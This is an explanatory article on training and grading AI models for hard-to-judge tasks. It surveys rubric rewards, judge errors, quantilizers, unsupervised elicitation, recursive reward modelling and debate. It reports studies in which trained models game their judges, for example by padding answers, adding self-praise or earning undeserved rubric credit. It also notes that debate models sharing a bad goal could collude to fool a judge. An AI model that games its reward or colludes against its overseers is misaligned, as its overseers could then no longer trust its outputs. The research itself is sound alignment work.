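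A briefing can badly mislead the director even if the judge correctly gives it full marks on all five criteria in the director's rubric. For example, it could report three small trials in which falls dropped sharply but leave out the largest trial, which found no effect. It could take its costs and predictions from the company that sells the programme. It could then mention that results may differ between populations, recommend full funding and fit on two pages.

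### What training on rubrics achieves

Experts write some rubrics, such as the ones physicians wrote for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Because experts are expensive, developers often have a language model write the criteria from a reference answer.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke success into 7 to 20 written criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They used these rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the main baseline, the same judge marked each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with rubrics beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Having the judge use the rubric to give one overall grade worked better than scoring each criterion and taking a weighted sum. Criteria written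 for each question also worked better than general criteria used for every question, such as whether the response is concise.

A further experiment, which trained on HealthBench's own questions, helps to show where the gain comes from:

| What the judge had besides the question and response | Score on other HealthBench questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
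| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The best rubric improves on no help by 12 points. The reference answer alone provides 7.8 of those points, and turning it into criteria adds the other 4.2. Rubrics therefore work best when someone already has a good answer, which for the briefing means an expert has already done the reading.

GPT-4o-mini graded the trained model both during training and on HealthBench, so the model may have gained some of its HealthBench points by learning what GPT-4o-mini rewards. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because answers on that test are either right or wrong.

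Companies have since reported using rubrics to train models for their own applications. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping assistant at Amazon that was trained with two kinds of criteria. General criteria cover safety, factual accuracy and formatting in every response, while specific criteria are written for a single request. On Amazon's own test of 200 conversations, 39% of responses met the editorial standard after training on automatically verifiable rewards alone. This rose to 48% with only the general criteria and 65% with only the specific ones. But with only the specific criteria, the assistant began to recommend duplicates and invent product IDs. Adding the general criteria largely stopped this, and 63% of responses still met the standard.

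In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen application team keeps its grading principles in an editable document, which a judge model uses to write criteria for each comparison. When the team finds a grading mistake, it can edit the document instead of retraining a reward model.

### When the judge is wrong

A rubric score can rise without any improvement in quality for two reasons. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures them separately. In verifier failure, the judge gives credit for a criterion that the response doesn't meet. In rubric-design failure, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something important, as it does for the director's misleading briefing.

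To measure verifier failure, the researchers, from the AI data company Scale AI, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the judging. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge was rejected by all three panel models.

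| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, most of the newly credited criteria were false gains according to the panel. This model's HealthBench score rose from 21% to 29%, then fell to 28%, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 32%. Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in false credit.

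Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 false credits into three groups of similar size. The examples here apply them to the briefing:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** The rubric requires a limitation and its effect on the estimate, but the briefing only names the limitation.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The briefing never gives the cost per fall prevented, but the judge infers it from other figures and gives credit.
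- **Loose matches (29%).** The judge counts a trial of general exercise classes as a trial of a fall-prevention programme.

GPT-OSS-120B gave about one-seventh as many false credits as GPT-4o-mini, but in almost the same proportions. Putting only one requirement in each criterion should therefore help with either judge.

The panel can be wrong too. GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts' pass-or-fail grades about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits they rejected in its runs may have been deserved.

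Judges also differ in the mistakes they make. When people checked 100 verdicts for Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 had wrongly accepted 25 and wrongly rejected none, while Claude Sonnet 4 had wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 13. Wrongly accepting a criterion is probably more dangerous in training, because the model being trained can learn to produce more responses that earn undeserved credit.

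Developers may be able to tell when to stop training without a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues have the model being trained write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising, so it didn't show when to stop. But the new measure tracks how well answers meet the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric omits.

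Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one known bias at a time:

biased reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on health questions and on instruction-following tasks, using each of four features in turn: certain words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

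On the health questions, the model began to exploit the bonus for blessings at about step 68, but didn't begin to exploit the bonus for self-praise until about step 460. Early in training, blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad ones. In both sets of tasks, the model exploited a feature sooner if it more often accompanied good answers. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it makes sense, because training for quality also encourages features that tend to accompany good answers.

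### When the rubric is wrong

A more accurate judge doesn't fix a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to medical questions from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel favoured the original model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

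| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The share of criteria that the model met rose from 26% to 60% for safety disclaimers, from 28% to 46% for lists of items, and from 21% to 34% for specific facts. It fell from 59% to 53% for criteria that required the answer to leave something out.

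The answers also became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for what to include had more false claims but not a higher error rate. The longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

Conciseness fell most because the rubrics gave it little weight, which is broadly consistent with the theorem on omitted attributes. Such gaps are hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way the answer could mislead.

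Models that write rubrics can also add pointless requirements. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from RubricHub, the collection that supplied the rubrics for both studies. The rubric is for a question about the age at which children usually get a certain elbow injury. Its 16 criteria require a brief answer, but also a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

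When the panel rated answers without the rubric, its instructions still named five qualities to rate and told the judges to pay special attention to false claims. These instructions were in effect a second, shorter rubric, so the ratings are not a neutral measure of quality. No people rated the answers' overall quality.

Still, the results fit the explanation that the rubrics put too little weight on faults. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The model was the same, so the smaller fall reflects different questions, not different training. The size of the fall also varied with the judge. In a comparison of all four training runs, overall quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B.

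Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment on following complex instructions, with about seven expert-curated criteria per request. The number of answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while the average length fell by a third.

### Making the judge harder to exploit

Yang and colleagues randomly leave out some criteria at each training step, a method they call rubric dropout. They still score all responses to a request on the same criteria, so the scores remain comparable.

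If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, a briefing that beats another on one criterion loses its lead half the time, but one that leads on three criteria loses its whole lead only one time in eight. Dropout halves both leads on average, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion still earns reward. That reward becomes less steady, though, which may slow the model's learning of the shortcut. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

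GPT-4o-mini judged an 8-billion-parameter model's answers during training, and a stronger judge graded the trained model's answers to new questions. The table compares ordinary training with training that dropped about half the criteria. ResearchQA is a set of scholarly questions.

| Test | Training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | Ordinary | 31.2% | 28.2% |
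| HealthBench-Hard | With dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | Ordinary | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | With dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would give better results than continuing with dropout. But finding that point requires a better judge, which in this study cost about 20 times as much, so dropout is still useful. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

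Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight, so the requirement usually remains. Dropping similar criteria as a group added another 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the test and model size.

Dropout mainly addresses verifier failure, and it only partly fixes it. On HealthBench-Hard, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and the stronger judge rejected fell from 40% to 37%. The stronger judge also used rubrics, so these results don't show what happened to qualities that the rubrics omit.

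Another way to address verifier failure is to have a program check each criterion that has a definite answer, such as a number or a date. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts the relevant value from the response without access to the correct value, and a program compares the two. A judge model grades the remaining criteria.

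The Huawei researchers tested this on questions about images. Adding the program lowered the rate of undeserved credit from 15.1% to 11.5% for responses with no final answer, and from 21.2% to 18.0% for responses designed to fool the grader.

The method also divides criteria into essential and additional ones, and failing any essential criterion reduces the reward to zero. Under this rule, a briefing with no trial results would score 0 instead of 0.7. The complete method averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for training only on whether the final answer was correct.

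For the briefing, a program could check costs and trial sizes against the sources, leaving the judge model fewer criteria to get wrong. This wouldn't help with a trial missing from the rubric, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete rubrics can still limit their method.

### Changing what gets graded

A fixed rubric can penalise only the faults that its author foresaw. In Alibaba's system, the judge model sees two responses, lists the differences between them and writes criteria about those differences. It then gives each criterion a score vₖ from −2 to 2, depending on which response is better, and the preference for one response over the other is

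s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

During training, the system compares each response with one randomly chosen response to the same request, which takes far fewer comparisons than pairing every response with every other.

This mainly addresses rubric-design failure. If one briefing includes the largest trial and the other doesn't, the judge can write a criterion about it even though nobody listed the trial in advance. But if both briefings leave it out, the judge has no difference to notice.

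Jia and colleagues compared three rewards in otherwise identical training runs. The average score on five benchmarks was 68.4 with an ordinary reward model, 69.4 with rubrics applied to one response at a time and 71.3 with the pairwise method. The evidence for a broad improvement is modest, because more than two-thirds of the pairwise method's advantage over the reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, and the score on another, EQ-Bench, fell by a point.

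Some questions are so open that nobody can write a precise rubric for them, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite the questions. For example, one user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A simple rewrite narrowed this to the limit in a particular medical guideline. All four of the model's sample answers then failed every criterion in the resulting rubric, so they provided no training signal.

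The method is to take answers from several stronger models, pick out one or two key points, and build a scenario in which a good answer has to include those points. The testosterone question became a case about an Olympic powerlifter with an unusually high test result. Ten of the 13 criteria for this version separated better answers from worse ones.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model scored 71.0 before this training. Rubric training on the original questions lowered the score to 68.6. The full method, which rewrites the questions and discards those that are too easy or too hard for the model, raised it to 76.5. Without the discarding step the score was 69.7, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the gain. The trained model also improved by an average of 6.3 points on tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning that its training hadn't covered.

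Rewriting addresses rubric-design failure by making precise criteria possible, and it may also reduce verifier failure. Judges agreed with each other more often when a criterion stated the required facts than when it left the judge to decide what was accurate, although the study had only 59 criteria of the vaguer kind.

The director's question could be turned into a case about an invented county, with descriptions of four trials, one of which lost half its participants. The model would have to say how that loss affects the estimated benefit, and a judge could grade the answer fairly reliably. This would train a skill needed for the briefing, but whoever wrote the case has already chosen the trials and decided which weakness matters. The director needs the model to do both itself.

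## Can a system be trained without anyone grading its answers?

Whoever writes a rubric has to know in advance what a good answer contains. Suppose the county instead has 500 ungraded briefings that good epidemiologists wrote in past years. A model can learn to imitate these briefings, or learn to reason in ways that make their conclusions more likely. It can also learn without using the briefings, by looking for judgements that agree with one another. None of these methods requires a person to grade the model's own briefings.

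### Telling the expert's answer from the model's

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of imitation, maximises E[ln π(a* | x)], where a* is the expert's answer to request x. This teaches the model what experts write but not how they think. A finished briefing, for example, doesn't record why the epidemiologist discounted a trial. The model could write out reasoning z before its answer, but the probability of the expert's answer is then a sum over every z the model might have written, and there are far too many to add up.

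Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid the sum with inverse reinforcement learning. They look for a reward r such that a model trained on r, with the usual KL penalty of weight β, would make the experts' answers as likely as possible. To improve r, they move its parameters in the direction

(1/β) × (average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over the model's answers)

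where ∇r is the direction that raises the reward of a given answer. Each step raises the reward for what experts write and lowers it for what the model writes. The steps cancel out when r can no longer tell the two apart.

In their method, RARO, the reward comes from a critic. The model reasons and answers, and the critic sees this answer beside the expert's and tries to pick out the expert's. One language model plays both roles. It earns these rewards, which worked well for mathematics:

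| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the model's answer | 0 | 1 |

The critic's best strategy is to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. Without this option, it would have to guess between two equally good answers, and the model would receive random rewards.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and on general mathematics and poetry. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and one with 7 billion for mathematics and poetry.

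| Task | Before training | Fine-tuning on expert answers | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, correct | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the expert's poem | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | No verifier exists |

The critic also learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones to some extent. Using it to choose among 16 answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model in a knockout tournament raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. The poetry result is weaker evidence because GPT-5 picked the winners.

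The method assumes that the experts' answers are good and that they differ from the model's answers only in quality. If the experts open every county briefing with the same disclaimer, the critic can use it to identify their answers. The model will then learn to write the disclaimer, which is harmless but doesn't improve the briefing. In the experiments, the model also cycled through tricks for fooling the critic, which tended to forget old ones. Cai and colleagues countered this by showing the critic answers from earlier in training. This raised the smaller model's accuracy in mathematics from 35.4% to 41.3%, but the rewards in poetry still swung up and down.

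Later papers use the critic in different ways. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses a continuous reward, the probability the judge assigns to an answer being the reference. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a critic to a verifier that checks only part of the task. For the briefing, a program could check the figures while the critic compares everything else with the epidemiologists' work.

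### Choosing from the top tenth

A quantilizer combines imitation with a proxy score, but limits how much harm a bad score can do. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as an alternative to systems that maximise. A quantilizer starts with a distribution D of actions that a person might plausibly take, ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the best fraction q. For example, a language model that imitates epidemiologists could write 100 briefings. A program could then count the relevant trials in each and choose randomly among the top ten, which approximates a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

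No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by a hidden cost c(a), which the proxy ignores and which is never negative, and then adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q

For q = 0.1, the expected cost is therefore at most ten times what it would be under D, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. Suppose one imitated briefing in 1,000 contains a persuasive error that costs the county $1 million, for an average cost of $1,000 per briefing. In the worst case, the proxy ranks all the flawed briefings in the top tenth. The quantilizer then picks a flawed briefing 1% of the time, which raises the average cost to $10,000. A system that maximised the proxy might pick a flawed briefing every time, costing the county $1 million each time.

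The drawback is weaker selection. With the noisy score from earlier, where half of a high score was luck, a 0.1-quantilizer's briefings would average about 1.2 standard deviations above the typical one in true quality, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows how much the guarantee depends on hidden effects being losses rather than gains. Suppose half of the imitated briefings bring a hidden gain of $1 million and the other half a hidden loss of $1 million. The average hidden effect is zero, but the top tenth might all come from the losing half. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a performance guarantee.

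Carey tested quantilizers in three video games and simulations, each with a flawed proxy. In one, the proxy rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning it learned to lean forward and fall over. Quantilizers achieved higher true scores than reinforcement learning in all three. But they clearly beat plain imitation only for the hopping robot, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

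The bound also weakens when an agent quantilizes one step at a time. Over ten choices with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. The director's developers should therefore rank whole briefings instead of individual sentences.

### Making a known answer more likely

Another approach rewards reasoning for leading to a known good answer. The model reads the request and writes its reasoning, z. The computer then inserts the reference answer, a*, and calculates how probable the model finds it after that reasoning. Nobody has to judge whether some other answer means the same thing. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced one version, called VeriFree. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared it with several others:

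| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| VeriFree | π(a* \| x, z) |
| RLPR | The average probability of each token in a* |
| Log-probability | ln π(a* \| x, z) |
| JEPO | ln of the average of π(a* \| x, zᵢ) over a group of reasoning attempts |

VeriFree's reward is the probability that the model would reproduce the reference answer exactly, which even an epidemiologist wouldn't do with a colleague's briefing. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words), each calculated given the tokens before it, so it shrinks as answers get longer. Suppose better reasoning raises the probability of every token from 0.5 to 0.8. For a three-token answer, such as a percentage, the reward rises from 0.13 to 0.51. For a 1,000-token briefing, it rises from about 10⁻³⁰¹ to 10⁻⁹⁷, and both are effectively zero for a training algorithm.

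Taking the logarithm solves the numerical problem, since the reward in the example rises from −693 to −223. But it doesn't make the model reason well about long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems with short answers and on long proofs. For the proofs, they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each point in the reference. Lower is better. These are the results for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters:

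| Training | Short answers, correct | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 3.27 | 226 |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 18.3% | 2.77 | 5 |
| VeriFree | 56.5% | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average probability (as in RLPR) | 57.4% | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 2.77 | 5 |

On short answers, all three rewards slightly beat reinforcement learning that checked whether the answer was correct, which reached 55.9%. On proofs, the model trained with VeriFree learned nothing. The other two rewards got results by eliminating the reasoning (the five remaining tokens are formatting), which made them equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. The reasoning probably began to shrink because, at the start of training, shorter reasoning was correlated with a more probable reference. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues forced the reasoning to stay long, performance got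 worse. They note that JEPO's developers eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, with about ten times as much training. Perplexity also doesn't show whether any of these models could write a correct proof.

Similar rewards improved poetry only slightly in experiments by Cai and colleagues. The 7-billion-parameter model's poem beat the expert's 3.9% of the time, compared with 5.9% after fine-tuning.

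The underlying assumption is that a good response makes the reference more probable. This is reasonable when the reference is "24%", which can be written in only a few other ways. But two excellent briefings can have almost no sentences in common, and most of the tokens in a reference briefing depend on its author's wording rather than on a careful reading of the trials. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the log-probability by the answer's length and uses whichever of several equivalent references is most probable. Having several references helps when the answer is a number, but nobody could supply every acceptable briefing. *GeneralThinker* (2026) applies its reward only to a short final answer. Developers could do something similar by hiding one conclusion of an old briefing from the model, such as the estimated reduction in falls, and rewarding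 reasoning that makes it more probable.

The reference also has to come from outside the model. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), researchers gave a model a bonus when its own response was probable. The model learned to write long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

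### Labels that agree with each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use neither grades nor examples of good answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model, one that has learned only to predict text. The idea is that such a model already has concepts such as "true" and "helpful", so training only has to bring them out. ICM gives the model a set of unlabelled claims, such as "briefing A is more candid than briefing B", and searches for the set of labels, D, with the highest score:

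U(D) = α × Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

Here yᵢ is the label on claim xᵢ, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest. The second part rules out sets of labels that contradict each other, such as marking both "A is more candid than B" and "B is more candid than A" as true.

Suppose briefings A and C discuss the trials' weaknesses, while B and D don't. Given either "A beats B" or "C beats D", the model assigns a 90% probability to the other. Given either "B beats A" or "D beats C", it assigns a 70% probability to the other.

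| Labels | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| A beats B, C beats D | ln 0.9 + ln 0.9 = −0.2 |
| B beats A, D beats C | ln 0.7 + ln 0.7 = −0.7 |
| A beats B, D beats C | ln 0.1 + ln 0.3 = −3.5 |

The mixed labels score worst because no single concept explains them. The correct labels score higher than the exactly reversed ones only because the model already associates the word "candid" with admitting weaknesses.

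With thousands of claims, there are far too many possible sets to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label about eight claims at random.
2. Pick another claim, or return to an old one, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the best score.
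4. Keep the new set if U has risen. If U has fallen by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T), then return to step 2.

T starts at 10 and shrinks during the search, so early on the search can accept a worse set of labels to escape a poor starting point. The developers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

The table compares this with training on other labels. The test for the third task was whether the model agreed with the majority of four human raters.

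| Task | Trained on outside labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is a solution to a mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Is a claim about a common misconception true? | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (one rater per pair) | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

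People got only about 60% on the last task. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. Another reward model scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained on Anthropic's human labels. The ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

Unsupervised methods stop matching training on correct labels as the training set grows. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that correct labels gave better results with about 30,000 examples, but not with about 2,000. Their explanation is that larger training runs teach the model new things, whereas unsupervised methods only bring out what it has already learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why unsupervised methods work. It treats coherence as a way to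 favour explanations to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability, which guards against overfitting to a small set of labels.

ICM can't find a preference that the model doesn't already associate with the task. When Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. Anthropic adds that the basic method doesn't work with long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once, 160 in one experiment. With two-page briefings, that would be 320 pages, not counting the trials themselves.

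### Coherent and wrong

Labels can be perfectly coherent and still wrong. If the model's strongest concept of a good briefing is one that sounds official, labels that favour official-sounding briefings will predict one another very well and never conflict.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how easily this happens. They used several unsupervised methods, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute, but not ICM itself. In one test, the methods labelled political statements as true or false. Nearly all of them, including the relative of ICM, gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. In another, the researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to each mathematics problem. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than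 10 percentage points.

Rare failures are also hard to find without labels. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe sequences of computer commands, no unsupervised method had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to political opinions as to arithmetic, although the opinions had no correct answer. Combining methods helped in some cases but not reliably.

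More consistency checks might expose some wrong sets of labels. For example, if a model rates a trial as too weak to trust, it shouldn't rely on that trial two paragraphs later. The AI Security Institute's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* points out that the model would have to find most such connections itself, and that nobody knows whether checking a limited number of them would make all its answers consistent. It is also unknown whether this training can correct a model that starts with bad goals. Wen and colleagues still want people to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

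### Can a model exceed its source?

An imitator trained against a critic does best when its output is indistinguishable from the experts'. A good enough critic would learn to reject briefings that are better than the experts' as well as those that are worse. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that self-play fine-tuning, in which a model repeatedly trains to prefer expert answers to those of its previous version, has the same target. An imitator can still beat individual experts if their mistakes differ. If each epidemiologist misreads a different tenth of the trials, a model that learns the most common reading of each trial will avoid most of the errors. A quantilizer can beat the experts' average, but only by choosing something an expert might have written.

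Rewarding a model for matching a reference answer doesn't constrain its reasoning, so the model can find better arguments than the answer's source wrote down. It can also solve problems that the source couldn't. But if a reference briefing recommends a pilot and better reasoning leads to full funding, training will penalise the better reasoning.

ICM can beat people because it draws on the pretrained model, but it is also limited by what that model knows. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rewarding a model by its own judgement can only sharpen knowledge it already has.

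Researchers could verify that ICM beat people at identifying bloggers' gender because the bloggers had reported it, and that RARO found correct solutions to Countdown because a program can do the arithmetic. Neither kind of check exists for the briefing as a whole. Epidemiologists could compare 100 of the model's briefings with their colleagues' without knowing who wrote which. That brings back human grading, but on a much smaller scale, and a model that never trains on the grades can't learn to exploit the graders' weaknesses. The epidemiologists might still mark down a better briefing because they couldn't recognise that it was better.

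For questions that a large trial has settled, developers could instead give the model only the studies published before the trial, then check whether its briefing judged that evidence correctly. This works only if the model wasn't trained on reports of the trial, and most models probably were if the trial was published before their training ended.

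## Can supervision of easy tasks train a system for tasks nobody can grade?

A large trial gives developers an answer to grade against, but the director mostly needs advice on questions that no large trial has settled. If people can't grade that advice reliably, developers can either break the grading into pieces that people can judge, or train the model on tasks that people already grade well and rely on the skill carrying over.

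### Breaking a judgement into smaller ones

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses simpler models to help people grade harder work. Developers might first train one model to compare figures with their sources and another to search for missing trials, since people can grade both tasks. The director then grades briefings with these models' help, and developers use her grades to train a model that writes briefings. That model could help her grade something harder, such as a ten-year plan for her department. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a closely related method, iterated amplification, which builds the training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions.

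Mistakes at each stage carry over to the next. If the search model overlooks trials published in other languages, briefings that leave those trials out will get good grades, and the briefing model won't learn to look for them. Debate adds a model that is rewarded for finding such mistakes.

### A debate over one sentence

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In a common version, one model writes an answer, a second model criticises it, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. Based on the verdict, the writer gets a reward r between 0 and 1 and the critic gets 1 − r, so a higher reward for one means a lower reward for the other.

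Suppose the briefing states that the programme reduces falls by 24%, and the critic objects that this is too high. The writer replies that 24% is the average result of three trials, each of which counted falls among everyone who enrolled. The critic says the second trial did not, and cites a table in its published report. The director opens the report and finds that the trial enrolled 318 people, but the table counts falls among only 212 of them. The writer loses this point and therefore the debate.

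The director has read a short exchange and one table. She didn't have to read three trials or know that people who drop out of a trial can distort its results.

The honest side is meant to win because any defence of a false claim must include another false statement. If the 24% figure is wrong, the critic can attack a false statement in the writer's defence, then the false statement used to defend that one, until they reach something the director can check. If the figure is right and the writer defends it only with true statements, the critic has no error to find. If each statement depends on ten others, through three levels, there are 1,000 basic facts, but the debate follows a single path and the director checks only one of them. Irving and colleagues proved, for an idealised version, that a judge with limited computing power can use such debates to settle problems far more complex than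 it could solve alone.

Debate should be particularly good at exposing omissions. The director would have to search the literature again to discover that a briefing leaves out the largest trial, but if a critic names the trial, she can confirm in a minute that it exists.

Debate is mainly a way to produce a training signal. After training, developers discard the critic, and users see only the writer's first answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about experiments at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the writer learns to give correct answers. They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try to win. Models that already shared a bad goal could cooperate to fool the judge.

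### Flaws that neither side can find

A critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose the writer claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the claim is false but doesn't reveal the factors, which could take an impractical amount of computing to find. The writer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The critic knows that this is false for at least one range but has to guess which. The writer then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and so on, until the critic is almost certainly disputing a true statement.

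This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that it also arose naturally in earlier experiments. It could arise in a briefing whose estimate rests on forty small statistical adjustments. The critic might see from the raw data that the final estimate can't be right, but not be able to tell which adjustment caused the error.

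Their solution changes what the second model has to do:

1. The first model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The second model, the estimator, gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and predicts whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover divides that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats. In the last round, a person judges a small claim directly.

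The prover earns a reward when the next round's probabilities, or the person's judgement in the final round, show that the estimator erred in the direction the prover predicted. To win, the prover must therefore find a particular mistake in the estimator's probabilities. If neither model can find the flaw in an argument, the estimator wins.

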